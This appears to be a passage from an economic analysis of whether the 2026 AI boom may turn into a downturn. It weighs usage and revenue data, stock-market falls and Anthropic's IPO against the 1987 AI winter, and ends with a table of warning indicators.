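OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). ChatGPT had a little over 800 million in October 2025, so the number has grown by up to half in about a year. Business use is less widespread. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

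Both numbers measure how many users AI has, but not how much work they do with it. A company where one employee sometimes asks a chatbot for help may count the same as one that runs its whole customer service on AI. High adoption also does little to protect vendors from losses. The Commerce Department estimated that most Fortune 500 companies already used some AI in 1994, when AI vendors had been losing money for years.

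There is less evidence that customers profit from AI than that they use it. In the survey *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than before. The companies that do benefit may still be gaining more than they used to, which this share would not show. Businesses may also pass their savings on to customers through lower prices, in which case AI is useful without raising profits. But managers who see no effect on profit will find it easy to cut AI spending in a bad year.

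The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated in November that data center construction had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $90–100 billion in an economy of more than $30 trillion. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money is spent on imports, which do not count toward GDP. Including the extra spending that came with higher share prices, the gain was about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

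A halt in construction would therefore hurt foreign suppliers as well as the American economy. Furman's estimates also suggest that building for AI has so far contributed more to the economy than using AI has.

Anthropic's sales are the best counterargument, since thousands of businesses greatly increased their spending on its models within a year. Some of these businesses may be experimenting, as many buyers of VP-Expert were in 1989. Before the filing, Morningstar analyst Harrison Rolfes said that judging Anthropic's income would require data on how many customers stay and how long their contracts last. A year of very fast growth provides little evidence about either, because most customers have not yet had to decide whether to renew.

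### The fall in share prices

The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies dominated by technology, reached a record in early October 2026 and then fell in several steps. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that AI shares dropped in the first week of November after midterm voters backed limits on data centers. On November 20 the S&P 500, a broader index, fell 3.7% in a day. The Associated Press (2026) attributed both the year's earlier gains and the slide to AI stocks in *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*.

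By November 25 the Nasdaq 100 had briefly fallen 20% from its record, and the decline had wiped out more than $8.5 trillion. Six chip companies accounted for over 60% of that loss. The index then partly recovered. *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it closed the month almost 14% below the record but about 7% higher than at the start of the year.

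This fall was much smaller than the one after March 2000, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 78%. Some of the causes had little to do with demand for AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left and soon been reinstated, and was under scrutiny because advanced Nvidia chips had ended up in China. But on December 4 investors were worried about AI companies in particular. The S&P 500 fell about 1.5% that day even though more of its stocks rose than fell, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). CoreWeave lost 12%, and Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years.

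One-day share price moves are a poor guide to the outlook for AI, however. Shares in the chip maker AMD rose 8.4% on Tuesday, December 1, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), and fell almost as much that Friday. The outlook is unlikely to have improved and worsened by that much within four days.

Anthropic went public during the slide. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, calls the offering the largest on record. The shares opened 34% above the offer price of $83, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Within a week they slipped below $83. Investors were still willing to put very large sums into an AI laboratory, but they disagreed widely about its value.

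### Arguments for and against a downturn

Tully's argument is the strongest on the pessimistic side, because it does not require AI to fail. The laboratories commit to some of their costs years before they know what their revenue will be. A laboratory that planned for its revenue to triple could be in difficulty if revenue only doubled.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organizations will mostly set the pace of its effects. They do not predict a crash, but if they are right, revenue might grow more slowly than AI's abilities. A company that builds data centers to match the models' progress may then have them ready years before customers can make full use of them. Telecom carriers made a similar mistake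 in the late 1990s, when they built for traffic that arrived much later.

Senator Elizabeth Warren was more concerned about who would bear the losses, and warned Anthropic's chief executive in October that the share sale could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. The danger is greater than in 1987 because AI shares are now a large part of the main stock indexes and many people own them through retirement funds.

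The best optimistic argument is that models are becoming able to do much more valuable work. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, rising from around an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026. Expert systems never improved nearly this fast, and their rules became harder to maintain as the systems grew.

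Better models do not guarantee higher profits, because competitors may improve just as fast and force prices down. But better models make customers less likely to lose interest, and a company that found little use for the models of 2025 may find plenty for those of 2027.

People who sell AI, or advice about AI shares, make weaker arguments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, but OpenAI plans to sell its own shares in 2027. Luke Lango, an investment newsletter editor, suggested on December 1 that selling pressure was running out because bad news had stopped pushing prices to new lows. AI shares fell sharply three days later. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research was more careful, calling Anthropic's listing a critical step in reassuring the market but "really just the beginning".

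The vote against data centers could hurt chip makers but help the owners of existing data centers. If local limits slow construction, chip makers would lose orders, while owners could charge more because data centers would be scarcer. This slump would look like a bust in chip makers' accounts even if customers wanted more computing than they could get.

### Five separate forecasts

Predictions of an "AI crash" often combine several outcomes that differ a good deal in how likely they are.

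Share prices will quite likely fall further at some point, simply because investors have priced in so much growth. At nearly $2 trillion, Anthropic was valued at more than 40 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. Investors could decide that 20 times was enough, which would halve the price without any change in the business.

A fall in suppliers' sales is the next most plausible kind of downturn. Slower expansion by the large buyers would be enough to cause it, and three of them already have negative cash flow. The timing is very uncertain because Epoch AI's figures show sales still growing fast, and orders can be placed long before delivery.

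A downturn would probably reduce funding more for some laboratories than for others. Anthropic has enough cash for several bad quarters, while OpenAI needs investors willing to buy shares in its planned listing. A laboratory with less cash and weaker sales could fail or sell itself even if the industry kept growing, as LMI did while Gensym's founders went on to build a larger business.

Use of AI is the least likely of the commercial measures to fall. The owner of a running data center, including one who bought it out of bankruptcy, has good reason to sell its capacity at almost any price that covers electricity and staff. Anthropic earns about twice what it spends on computing, so it might not have to raise prices if investors stopped funding it. Laboratories that sell below cost would have to raise theirs, and some of their free users might leave.

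Cheap data center capacity left over from a bust would help users for a shorter time than cheap telecom fiber did. Tully notes that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data center. Fiber can stay useful for decades, but chips wear out or become outdated within years. Someone who bought a failed data center in 2028 would get a building and power supply that last, but would soon need to replace the chips.

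Technical progress depends partly on continued chip purchases, because researchers need computing power to train and test new models. But chips already installed would keep running in a downturn, and progress can continue through a commercial slump, as it did when LeCun's group developed its check readers during the second winter. A cut in chip purchases in 2027 would probably slow model development more in 2028 or 2029 than in 2027.

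These outcomes could easily occur together. Suppose that by the end of 2028 AI shares have halved, chip sales are down 30%, two laboratories have merged, and people use AI for twice as much work as in 2026. An investor would call that a winter even though an office worker would not notice a downturn.

### What has changed since 1987

The most obvious difference is size. Anthropic alone took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $127 million a day. At that rate, it matches the 1993 revenue of the entire North American AI market ($600 million) in less than five days, or in about eleven after adjusting for inflation. Fixed investment is also far larger than anything at Symbolics.

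Use is also spread over many more people and tasks. An expert system did one job for one department, so it could fall out of use when a single developer left. A general-purpose model has hundreds of millions of users, who can start using it without a knowledge engineer. Companies that build the models deeply into their own software may still face some of the old maintenance problems, because somebody has to check the results each time the model or the work changes.

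AI companies still face one danger from 1987, that a much cheaper product could become good enough for their customers, as workstations did for users of Lisp machines. The closest equivalent today is the open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without paying the company that trained it. Amazon released one called Ergo on December 1, according to Xinhua. If such models became good enough for most work, Anthropic and OpenAI could lose sales even as total use of AI rose. Chip makers might then do well, as Sun did in the 1980s, since customers would still need computers to run the models.

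The "AI" label now attracts money, the opposite of its effect in 1990, so companies have a reason to apply it widely. Parekh counts SpaceX's listing in June as an AI offering, although the company is best known for rockets. Shares in Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, rose more than 18% on December 1 after reports that SpaceX would use its products to power a data center. The total value of "AI companies" could therefore include a good deal of aerospace and electrical equipment.

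Relabelling can inflate reported AI revenue as well as share values. Suppose a software company sells $500 million of AI products and $1 billion of older data-analysis tools. If it renames the tools "AI analytics", its reported AI revenue triples, although customers are buying the same products. When the label goes out of fashion, the company can change the name back, and its AI revenue will appear to collapse. Today's AI revenue totals may therefore exaggerate both the boom and any later bust.

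Double counting also inflates reported AI revenue. If a customer pays $100 for a coding tool, its maker pays an AI laboratory $60, and the laboratory pays a cloud company $30, the three companies together report $190 of AI revenue, although the customer spent only $100.

### Indicators to watch

The table lists measures that could distinguish the kinds of downturn. Its warning levels are rough judgments, set high enough that ordinary fluctuations should not reach them.

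| Indicator | Late 2026 | Warning level | Kind of downturn | Timing in past busts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | Almost 14% below its record on November 30 | More than 40% below for six months | Share prices | Early: the Nasdaq began falling in March 2000, while Cisco's and Lucent's sales were still rising |
| Capital spending by cloud companies | More than the cash coming in at three of the largest | Cuts of a fifth or more at several companies | Supplier sales | Fairly late: carriers' spending fell in 2001, after share prices |
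| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Growing about 2.5-fold a year | Two quarterly falls in a row | Supplier sales | Early in AI: Symbolics' product sales fell in fiscal 1987, before attendance at AAAI's conference did |
| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing | About $2.08 | Below $1 for two quarters | Laboratory funding | Unclear: LMI lost money for years before it failed |
| New money for laboratories | $81 billion from Anthropic's offering | OpenAI cancels its listing for lack of buyers | Laboratory funding | Late: AICorp could still go public in 1990 |
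| OpenAI's weekly users | 1.2 billion | Lower than a year before | Use | Internet use never fell after 2000, and nobody measured AI use year by year after 1987 |
| US businesses using AI | About a quarter | Lower than a year before | Use | No comparable figures |
| Length of task that models can complete | Doubling about every 3.6 months | Doubling takes more than a year | Technical progress | No comparable figures |

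Conference attendance and press coverage, which feature in many histories of the winters, are less useful indicators of a downturn. AAAI's national conference still drew large crowds a year after LMI, a Lisp machine maker, went bankrupt.

The last column of the table is based on only two cases. The first AI winter had no sizable industry to collapse, which leaves one commercial AI bust and one telecom crash, with different causes. Even if a signal had come early in both, that would be weak evidence, because a signal that is right half the time would be right both times by luck one time in four.

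Looking only at busts also leaves out the false alarms, market falls that no AI winter followed. The Nasdaq 100 entered a bear market, a fall of at least 20%, in April 2025, when new tariffs set off a wave of selling. Over the following year and a half, the index reached a new record and Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold.
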